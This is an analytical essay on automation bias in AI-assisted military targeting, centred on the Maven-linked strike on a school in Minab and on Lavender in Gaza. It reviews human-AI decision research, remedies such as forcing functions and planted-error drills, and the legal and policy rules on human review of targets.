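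A log of what each reviewer opened, and for how long, would help distinguish between the possible explanations for Minab. A reviewer who opened a recent image, saw the soccer pitch and approved the target because Maven had not flagged a problem would have shown the strong form of automation bias. One who could have opened that image in a minute, but did not because she expected Maven to flag any problem, would have shown the weak form. The fault lay with the data if she had no recent image, or with the command if she had no time to look for one.

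The Pentagon's investigators have spoken to service members involved in the strike, but interviews alone would not establish how much reviewers relied on Maven. Reviewers may misremember what they saw, as pilots did in a study by Mosier and colleagues, or may now believe they trusted Maven more than they did at the time.

Investigators would also need to know the decisions on other targets. They could learn little from the share of targets that reviewers rejected until the military had established what each target really was, including those it decided not to strike.

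Investigators could separate the software's influence from that of a bad file by giving the same files to fresh reviewers, some with Maven's recommendation and some without it. If both groups approved the mistaken target, the file would be the more likely cause. If many more reviewers approved it with the recommendation than without, the recommendation would have made a difference. The reviewers would have to be unfamiliar with the cases, so the test would need mistakes less famous than the strike on the Minab school.

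For Gaza, the most useful record would list, by date, the threshold score at which people named by Lavender became targets, the orders on checking those names, and the time officers spent checking them. If wrong identifications rose each time commanders lowered the threshold, while reviews still took 20 seconds, the lower threshold would explain the rise. If errors varied widely between officers with the same orders and workload, individual habits would explain more of them.

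Congress may get some of these records for Minab. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House deadline would start only when the Pentagon declared the report complete, and in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

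## Which tools, training and working methods reduce wrong reliance

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Suppose an analyst receives 100 flags, 90 of them right, and rejects two of the ten wrong ones and none of the right ones. After a warning about automation bias, she rejects six of the wrong ones but also ten of the right ones, so her mistakes rise from 8 to 14. The warning would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong flag did more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

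### What human review adds on average

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that experiments with different scoring could be compared. The gain over people alone was 0.64 standard deviations, and the shortfall against the better performer was 0.23.

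The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

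Imagery analysts may be more or less accurate than the AI they review. Pentagon data published in 2024, which Livingstone cites, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. At those rates, human review should help a great deal. But if the NGA is right that its models now match or exceed its analysts, a reviewer who freely overrules the models could make the results worse.

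Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one job.

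The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. In imagery work, the software might search for vehicles while the analyst works out what a site is used for. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided it.

### Explanations

In most experiments, explanations of a software's advice have made people more willing to accept it without making them better at spotting wrong advice. An explanation gives the reasons for the software's output, such as the long tube and number of axles that led it to label a vehicle a launcher. In principle, an analyst can then reject the label if the reasons are poor.

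In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be chance. At these rates, people given explanations would accept about 35 more right recommendations and perhaps six more wrong ones in every 1,000. They made better decisions overall because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only 25 per cent of the time, the same rates would have meant accepting about 12 more right recommendations and 17 more wrong ones.

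*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that participants overrode 29.1 per cent of wrong recommendations when the AI also showed them predicted outcomes, compared with an average of 35.1 per cent across all three versions of the experiment. They also followed correct recommendations slightly more often, at 83.8 per cent compared with an average of 81.6 per cent.

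Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that people given explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan. They accepted about as much advice as before, and the researchers concluded that the explanations mainly reassured people. An imagery analyst who reads an AI's explanation of a vehicle identification may likewise spend less time examining the image.

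In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. They similarly report that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that very technical or very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

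The earlier of the two meta-analyses found that explanations made no significant difference, while the later one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. The later result does not show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors, because anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their average score if the AI is usually right.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). When the explanation made the AI's mistake obvious, over-reliance fell to zero. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation helps when it makes checking easy. That part of their analysis was exploratory, and they wanted more participants to confirm it. For the imagery analyst, this suggests that a dated second image beside the box would be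 more useful than a paragraph of reasons. The second image would not help with a good decoy, because neither it nor the software would show anything odd.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, to counter excessive doubt without encouraging excessive trust. This requires measuring trust accurately. Asking users how much they trust the system may not be enough, since students in Skitka's flight simulator study underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

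### Agreement between sources

Fusion software could show what each source indicated separately, so that an analyst can see whether the radar and the photograph agree. Mishra and colleagues tested this by showing some participants one assessment based on a car's photographs and another based on its specifications. They arranged the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw agreement still followed the advice more. Seeing disagreement did not change participants' decisions.

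In real intelligence work, agreement between a radar and a camera is usually informative, so an analyst would often be right to find it reassuring. It is worrying that people made no use of disagreement, which the analyst would most need to notice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and telling the user what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

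### Displayed confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if the software is right as often as its scores imply, so that 80 per cent of the identifications it scores at 80 per cent are correct. An analyst can use calibrated scores to decide which identifications to check. Suppose she has 200 identifications, half scored at 90 per cent and half at 60, and time to check 100. There are 50 errors, 40 of them in the lower-scored group. If she checks that group she can find up to 40 errors, compared with about 25 if she picks at random. She will still miss the ten errors scored at 90 per cent.

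A score can lose its calibration when the software is used in unfamiliar terrain or when the base rate changes. In the hypothetical search for members of an armed group, if developers calibrated the score where half the people were members and analysts then used it where only one person in 100 was, most of the names marked "95 per cent" would be wrong.

Even an accurate confidence score may not change what people do. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites research in which a simple indicator of confidence helped people decide when to rely on the AI, but the 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying confidence made no significant difference to performance. A military unit can at least test the score's accuracy by collecting the past month's flags scored at around 90 per cent, establishing what each object was, and checking whether about nine in ten flags were right.

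### Recording a judgement first

An analyst who writes down what she sees before the software shows its answer has to look at the evidence herself, and she leaves a record of whether the software changed her mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reviews earlier research that found people were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had already made a decision.

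That study's own participants showed no such benefit. Those who decided first and then saw an explanation comparing the AI's choice with an alternative over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw its advice at once. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was always even worse, which may have made the AI's choice look good.

Commitment to a first answer can also make people reject good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They kept a wrong answer about half the time when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong. Participants with experience of AI were no better at accepting correct advice, switching to the right answer 47.1 per cent of the time compared with 51.0 per cent for the others.

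The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may partly explain their low rate of following wrong advice. Holbrook's participants answered first too, but they could not look at the picture again, and most changed their minds when the robot disagreed. A first judgement probably protects people best when they can recheck the evidence after seeing the AI's answer.

An analyst who searches an image before the software's boxes appear may notice a launcher that the software missed. This is the clearest advantage of searching first, but none of these civilian experiments tested that kind of search.

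### Prompts that force a check

Designers can also require a step before people accept advice, such as waiting, answering a question or opening a second image. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, they significantly reduce over-reliance, though Mishra and colleagues note that they demand more effort. Romeo and Conti found that people were less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verification. It would help to know how much right advice people reject when these steps are required, because a step that merely makes acceptance tiresome could lead people to accept less advice, whether right or wrong.

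Yes-or-no questions are a weak way to prompt people to check the evidence. Before the strike on the school in Minab, the responsible commander had to state whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were sufficient. The commander answered yes to both, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation. About three dozen people took part in the process, but not all of them checked for themselves what the building was.

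A better prompt would ask for something the reviewer can only get by looking at the images. "Enter the date of the latest image and describe what people were using the building for" would have been harder to answer without noticing the soccer pitch. Reviewers can still invent an answer or copy the last one. A supervisor could compare a sample of the answers with the images to see how often that happens.

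### One forest under two workflows

The imagery analyst's search for missile launchers shows the drawbacks of these methods. Suppose her image of the forest has 60 sections, and 12 of them contain one launcher each. The software draws boxes around nine launchers and six timber lorries, 15 vehicles in all, and misses the other three launchers.

In the first workflow, she sees the boxes at once. She spends two minutes on each, rejects two of the lorries and accepts the rest. She doesn't search the 45 sections without a box. After half an hour, she has correctly reported nine launchers, reported four lorries as launchers and missed three launchers.

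In the second workflow, the software hides its boxes until she has searched all 60 sections, at two minutes each. She marks nine launchers and three lorries. When the boxes appear, she and the software agree on seven launchers and one lorry. They disagree about 11 vehicles:

- The software alone marked two launchers and five lorries.
- The analyst alone marked two launchers and two lorries.

She then spends five minutes on a second image of each disputed vehicle. She gets nine of the 11 right, but wrongly drops one launcher and wrongly keeps one lorry. Only the software had marked those two vehicles.

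| | Boxes first | Own search first |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes | 175 minutes |
| Wrong boxes rejected | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Right boxes rejected | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Launchers reported | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Lorries reported as launchers | 4 | 2 |

The second workflow reduces her errors from seven to four but takes 145 minutes longer. It also leads her to reject one correct box. She fails to catch one of the two remaining lorries because she and the software make the same mistake, so nothing prompts her to open a second image.

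She could instead keep the first workflow and open a second image for every box. At five minutes a box, this would take 75 minutes and might catch most of the lorries, but she would still miss the same three launchers. In an eight-hour shift she could cover 16 such forests by starting with the boxes and fewer than three by searching first. The quicker method makes sense for a routine survey that other people will follow up, but the slower one is easier to justify when a missile may hit whatever she reports.

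All these numbers are invented, and a unit would have to measure its own.

### Planted errors

A unit can find out how vigilant its analysts are by putting known errors into the software's output and counting how many they catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such exercises. Airport security services already do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage.

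The results can also help estimate how many real errors the analysts miss. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of the planted errors and find 40 real ones in the same period. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 50 of them, and the analysts missed ten. If the planted errors are easier to spot, there were more than 50. The planted errors may be easier because a lorry with a box around it is simpler to plant than a convincing decoy.

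Small tests measure an analyst's catch rate very imprecisely. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80 per cent, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. A unit would need about 100 planted errors to narrow that range to roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

The exercise should also include correct advice, because an analyst who rejects every doubtful box will catch most of the planted errors but also reject correct detections. To measure omission errors, the organisers could remove the software's box from a real launcher and see whether anyone reports it. They would have to record every change and restore the correct output before anyone used the images, because a falsely marked lorry could otherwise reach a target list.

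Planted errors may also keep analysts alert, as frequent errors seem to do in experiments. But analysts may come to assume that every odd case is a test and stop taking such cases seriously.

### Training

The evidence that training helps is thin. The West Point cadets had a low error rate, which suggests that training may help, but the study did not test the effect of a course. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

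A lecture that warns analysts about bad software may make them reject more advice, good and bad alike. Practice with feedback is more likely to teach them which advice to reject. Feedback combined with payment for accuracy made Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers more often. An instructor who uses old images of known sites can tell analysts within seconds whether they were right.

Analysts should practise with the software and terrain they will encounter at work. An analyst who learns that a model confuses lorries with launchers when they are under trees has a reason to check those cases and to accept the model's detections in open ground. She will need to learn the model's weaknesses again when developers update it, because the update may remove old ones and introduce new ones.

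To find out whether a course works, a service could randomly assign half its analysts to it and test everyone on the same images several weeks later. It would count the wrong boxes they accept, the right boxes they reject and the launchers they miss.

### Source standards and competing hypotheses

Intelligence services had rules for doubtful sources long before AI. Under a common NATO system, analysts grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. US analytic standards also include describing the quality of sources and separating evidence from assumption. A chatbot's summary fits poorly into these systems because the chatbot is not the original source of the information. If an analyst grades the summary as one source, readers may not see that it combines a reliable intercept with an anonymous post.

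The standards work best if the analyst traces each important claim to its original document and grades that document. In the case of the Chinese ship, she would have had to find the line in the intelligence about the manifest that supported the claim about nuclear components. Tracing takes minutes for one claim but hours for a long summary, so she might trace only the claims on which a decision depends.

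Another established method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst studying a house with a pickup truck outside would compare "military site" with "bakery" and look for records that only one could explain. In principle, this counters the habit of asking a machine only for supporting evidence.

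Experiments on the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

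Neither experiment involved AI. If a language model chooses the hypotheses and fills in the table, the result may look tidy but omit whatever the model missed. The analyst would gain more by listing the hypotheses herself and then asking the model for evidence against each one.

### Labels and a second analyst

The NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label marks products that no person prepared. This is useful because the readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that AI had helped write it. But such a label does not show how accurate the model is on that type of image, or whether anyone has since checked the result.

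An AI label could also make people discount good intelligence. The Israeli personnel who were less willing to approve strikes based on AI intelligence were, in effect, responding to a label, and the experiment could not show whether their caution was selective. Labels might be more helpful if they also described how the intelligence was checked, for example "AI identification; an analyst compared it with an image from 3 May". If nearly every report eventually involves some AI, the label "AI-assisted" alone will no longer help readers decide which reports to examine.

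A second analyst who has not seen the AI's output is a more independent check than one who reads the first analyst's file. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added to 100 per cent, then averaged several analysts' estimates. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent, far more than training in competing hypotheses did.

But independent review produces many disagreements. Suppose the software identifies 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them wrongly, and the first analyst accepts all the correct identifications and 30 of the wrong ones. The second analyst looks at the same 980 vehicles without the software's labels and identifies 80 per cent of them correctly. She will dispute 24 of the 30 errors, but also 190 correct identifications. If each dispute takes ten minutes, resolving all 214 will take about 36 hours, in addition to the time she spent on the 980 vehicles.

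Someone then has to settle the disputes with new evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. If a headquarters dropped every disputed identification, it would lose the 190 correct ones along with the 24 wrong ones. That loss may be acceptable for proposed strikes, but not for missile warnings.

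### The changes to Maven after Minab

On 22 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of the report, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more open-source information and tightened its reviews of planned targets. The new functions should catch errors "that human review may have missed," according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

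Staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike, so the changes add a function they thought it already had. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

The new check's independence depends mainly on what information it uses. A second model that reads the same outdated database entry will probably accept it too. Open-source material is more promising because it comes from outside the military's records. The school had its own website and was active on social media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that an automated comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag such anomalies for people to review.

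Using a different model to check an AI's work does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *AutoAnalysis* used an AI agent from another model family to check the work of its first agents, and the checker largely agreed with them. The paper still warns that agreement does not prove accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors.

An automated check could even let more errors through. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes, and hurried reviewers catch five. A new check flags eight of the mistakes, along with 50 correct targets. If reviewers spend an hour on each flagged target and catch all eight mistakes, two remain after 58 hours' work. Reviewing the whole list at that pace would take 1,000 hours. But if the check has the same gaps as the database and flags only three of the mistakes, and reviewers ignore everything it does not flag, seven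 remain instead of the five left by hurried review. Reviewers can avoid this by also examining a random sample of unflagged targets to estimate how many mistakes the check misses.

Public accounts of the changes do not give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. Lewis argues that a military can't tell whether its tools help or make things worse unless it assesses the effects of its operations afterwards. Such assessments would have to cover ordinary strikes as well as famous mistakes.

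Maven also cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases by itself. If it flags a compound as a school, someone has to change the original entry, or the next unit to draw up a target list from that database will start with the same mistake.

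## What law and military policy require of human review

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets but does not prescribe how. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's law of war manual also calls for feasible precautions.

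If there is doubt, the protocol also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is in civilian use. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

### Whether approving the output is enough

The protocol does not define "verify". Commanders have always relied on their staff, and nobody expects a general to inspect every photograph. By the same reasoning, she could rely on software if she has good grounds to think it reliable for the task. The objection is that a person who merely approves a recommendation adds no information to it, so the recommendation remains unverified.

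Whether a reviewer has done everything feasible depends largely on what else the reviewer could have done. An air-defence operator with 40 seconds to stop a missile may have only the computer's classification, and relying on it may be all that is feasible. An analyst who could open a recent image of a building in one minute, but approves the software's label without doing so, has not done everything feasible.

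The legal question therefore resembles the test for automation bias, since both depend on what evidence was available. An analyst who shows the weak form of the bias never consults that evidence, and may breach the duty to verify. One who shows the strong form sees the contrary evidence but defers to the machine anyway, so she may breach the rule on doubt or the duty to cancel. The two tests can still give different results, because a reviewer who skips a check because she wants to go home breaks the rule without any bias towards the machine.

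The law also sets no minimum accuracy, so a commander who knows that nine in ten of a system's identifications are correct has no legal threshold for judging whether that is good enough. The figure is little help in deciding whether the system has identified a particular house correctly.

### When the attacker chooses the pace

Britain defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" when it ratified the protocol, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include lack of time, which the enemy imposes in missile defence. In a planned air campaign, however, the attacker largely controls the pace.

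The ten reviewers in the earlier example had about 14 minutes for each target when the headquarters sent them 1,000 in a day. Spreading the same targets over five days would give them 72 minutes for each. If lawyers judge feasibility only after the commander has ordered 1,000 strikes, each reviewer can truthfully claim to have done everything possible in 14 minutes. A commander could then reduce the duty to verify by ordering a faster attack. If lawyers judge feasibility from the planning stage, the commander has to justify the pace as well.

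The wording of Article 57 favours the second reading, because the duty falls on planners too. But military considerations can justify haste, for example when a commander wants to hit many sites before the enemy can disperse. The case for haste is weaker when the target is a building that has stood for years, unless the commander has reason to think its occupants or equipment will soon leave.

Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that, according to legal experts, the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions to kill but places no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI. The faster AI makes those decisions, the less clear it is when and how often a person has to be involved.

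### Who answers for a wrong approval

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they used. The draft UN text on autonomous weapons also recognises that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement to the negotiators by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Convicting an individual is much harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An officer who sincerely believed a school was a barracks because software had identified it as one did not intend to attack a school. Automation bias produces this kind of mistake. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, meaning the attacker knew of a serious risk and went ahead. The UN mission on Minab was similarly stern, describing the failure to verify as worse than negligence.

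Armed forces can discipline people without proving a war crime. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because the crew had not known that the target was a hospital. Kahn expects the same approach to accidents with autonomous systems. She writes that militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground and will create similar ones for these accidents.

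Rules that hold the reviewing analyst responsible for errors could put the blame in the wrong place. If a headquarters allows 20 seconds to review each target, punishing the analyst who missed an error will do little to prevent the next one. The officer who set the pace had more power to prevent the error, though her name may not appear in the target's file.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn notes that the US chose this phrase over a requirement for direct human control, which would make some systems less safe.

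Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They attribute the gap to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person makes the final decision. In their view, the software has already shaped that decision by selecting what the person sees.

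In the forest example, the directive would apply to a missile that searched for launchers and chose one itself. The directive also mentions pointing out and prioritising possible targets, but as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which attacks only what an operator has selected. Patriot is semi-autonomous only in its semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the directive also covers. A platform like Maven does not fit easily into the directive's categories, because it passes a ranked list to an officer who then chooses a separate weapon.

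Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive in four ways:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the AI's reasoning.
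- Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they review new weapons.

The second proposal would require a large staff. If a careful review takes an hour at each of three stages, 1,000 targets a day would need 125 reviewers on duty at all times. The third proposal would help investigators, but a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and investigators would still need the reviewer's own log to see what the reviewer did.

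### The case that existing rules are enough

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in 2026, as Lyngaas reports. A stronger argument for the Pentagon's position is that the duty to verify applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. US doctrine and analytic standards also require intelligence staff to cross-check their analysis and describe their sources. An analyst who followed all these rules would not approve a target solely because an AI system recommended it.

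A rule that applied only to AI-generated targets could also miss serious errors. The Minab school was on the target list because of an outdated database entry, so staff could have argued that the rule did not apply. A requirement to look at a recent image of every fixed target would have covered the school whether or not AI had generated the target.

The Pentagon's argument is weaker because the existing rules are general. They do not specify which sources count as independent of the software or how long a check should take, and the false report about the Chinese ship exposed the lack of common rules for verifying AI output. The strike on Minab does not settle whether the rules are adequate, since people break adequate rules too. But if the existing duties are enough, the Pentagon should be able to show how its staff carry them out when they use Maven.

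Some members of Congress side with Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

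### International texts that name automation bias

Two international texts mention automation bias explicitly, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. Under the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The clause is broad enough to cover both an analyst using Maven and the officer who approves her work. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify what the training should achieve, so a state could comply by showing staff a slide presentation once a year.

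The second text comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In its May 2025 draft, the group tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than the declaration because it includes detecting the bias, which a state can only do by testing its staff or examining their decisions.

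However, the draft covers a narrower set of systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve falls outside that description, so the more demanding clause would not apply to the analysts and officers whose reliance on AI is discussed here.

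The December version of the draft records only provisional consensus, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that 128 states had until September 2026 to decide by consensus on a text that would not be binding. The group's last session of the year ran from 31 August to 4 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On the final day, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking delegates to keep the references to "preventing and mitigating bias" in the chair's revised paper. That phrase can also refer to bias in data, so it does not show that the clause on automation bias had survived.

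The group's mandate ended in 2026, which left the next step to the convention's Review Conference in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Under a consensus rule, even a few objectors can block an agreement.

### NATO and Britain

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They are broader in scope than Directive 3000.09 because they apply to AI generally, including NATO's version of Maven. But the principle on bias covers unintended bias in AI's development, use and data, and contains no specific instruction for staff to guard against trusting the output too much.

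Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI is somewhat more concrete. It requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and an inspector could check whether a particular system has them. Neither document sets a minimum review time or an acceptable rate of missed errors.

### Too few people to oversee the policy

The Pentagon has its own principles for responsible AI, but an audit published on 14 October 2026 shows that it has applied them unevenly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's chief AI office had supported responsible AI since 2022 but faced "collaboration and workforce challenges". According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

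In the same month, the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's own plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

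GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These figures appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 378 is too few to estimate how common such gaps are. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles are in a memo and lack the force of a department instruction.

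The audit bears only indirectly on automation bias because it did not measure how much anyone relies on AI. The Pentagon could discover through monitoring after deployment that a model has become less accurate or that reviewers have stopped catching its mistakes, but three people can do little to help 378 projects set up that monitoring. Filling all ten posts would not guarantee that monitoring covered reviewers as well as software.

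The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. A related earlier recommendation, to set a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

### The hearing of 16 September

A month before the audit, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn makes the same objection to relying on a human in the loop, although she has more confidence in the military's ability to train and test its own people.

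The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the hearing's five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody at the hearing could produce records of how reviewers had used Maven. The commission also cannot pass legislation. Military Times reports that five days after the hearing, three Democratic senators wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting speed of adoption ahead of governance.

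### Whether anyone could measure compliance

All of these rules leave room for a headquarters to claim compliance when its reviewers are checking very little. An inspector with access to its records could test some of those claims:

| Rule | What an inspector could measure | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Which evidence the reviewer opened, its date and the time spent on it | Whether a further check was feasible |
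| Directive 3000.09 | Whether operators could see the evidence and stop the attack | What level of judgement is "appropriate" |
| Political Declaration | How many people completed training, and their error rates before and after | How much improvement is enough |
| UN draft text | Whether the state tests for automation bias, and how many planted errors its staff catch | What "as much as possible" requires |
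| NATO and British principles | Whether each system has a named responsible person and a written means of control | Whether people use that control in practice |

Review times are better evidence that a reviewer didn't check than that she did. Twenty seconds is too short to search an image and compare it with an intercept. But a reviewer whose log shows 15 minutes may have just left the file open while she worked on something else. If headquarters made 15 minutes compulsory, more reviewers would probably do that.

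The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is even easier to misread. An unusually low rate is a reason to investigate, but a required minimum is a poor target because it can force reviewers to reject correct recommendations. Suppose that ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a rule requires reviewers to reject at least 5 per cent. Even if they catch all ten errors, they will have to reject 40 correct recommendations to reach 50.

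An inspector would learn more by sampling decisions. She could draw 200 approved targets at random and count those for which the reviewer had opened recent evidence from a source other than the software. If she counted 150, the true share across all approvals would probably be between 69 and 81 per cent. She could then ask why reviewers had not opened such evidence for the other 50. The log would also have to include the orders that set the number of targets and the deadline, so that she could tell who had hurried the reviewers.
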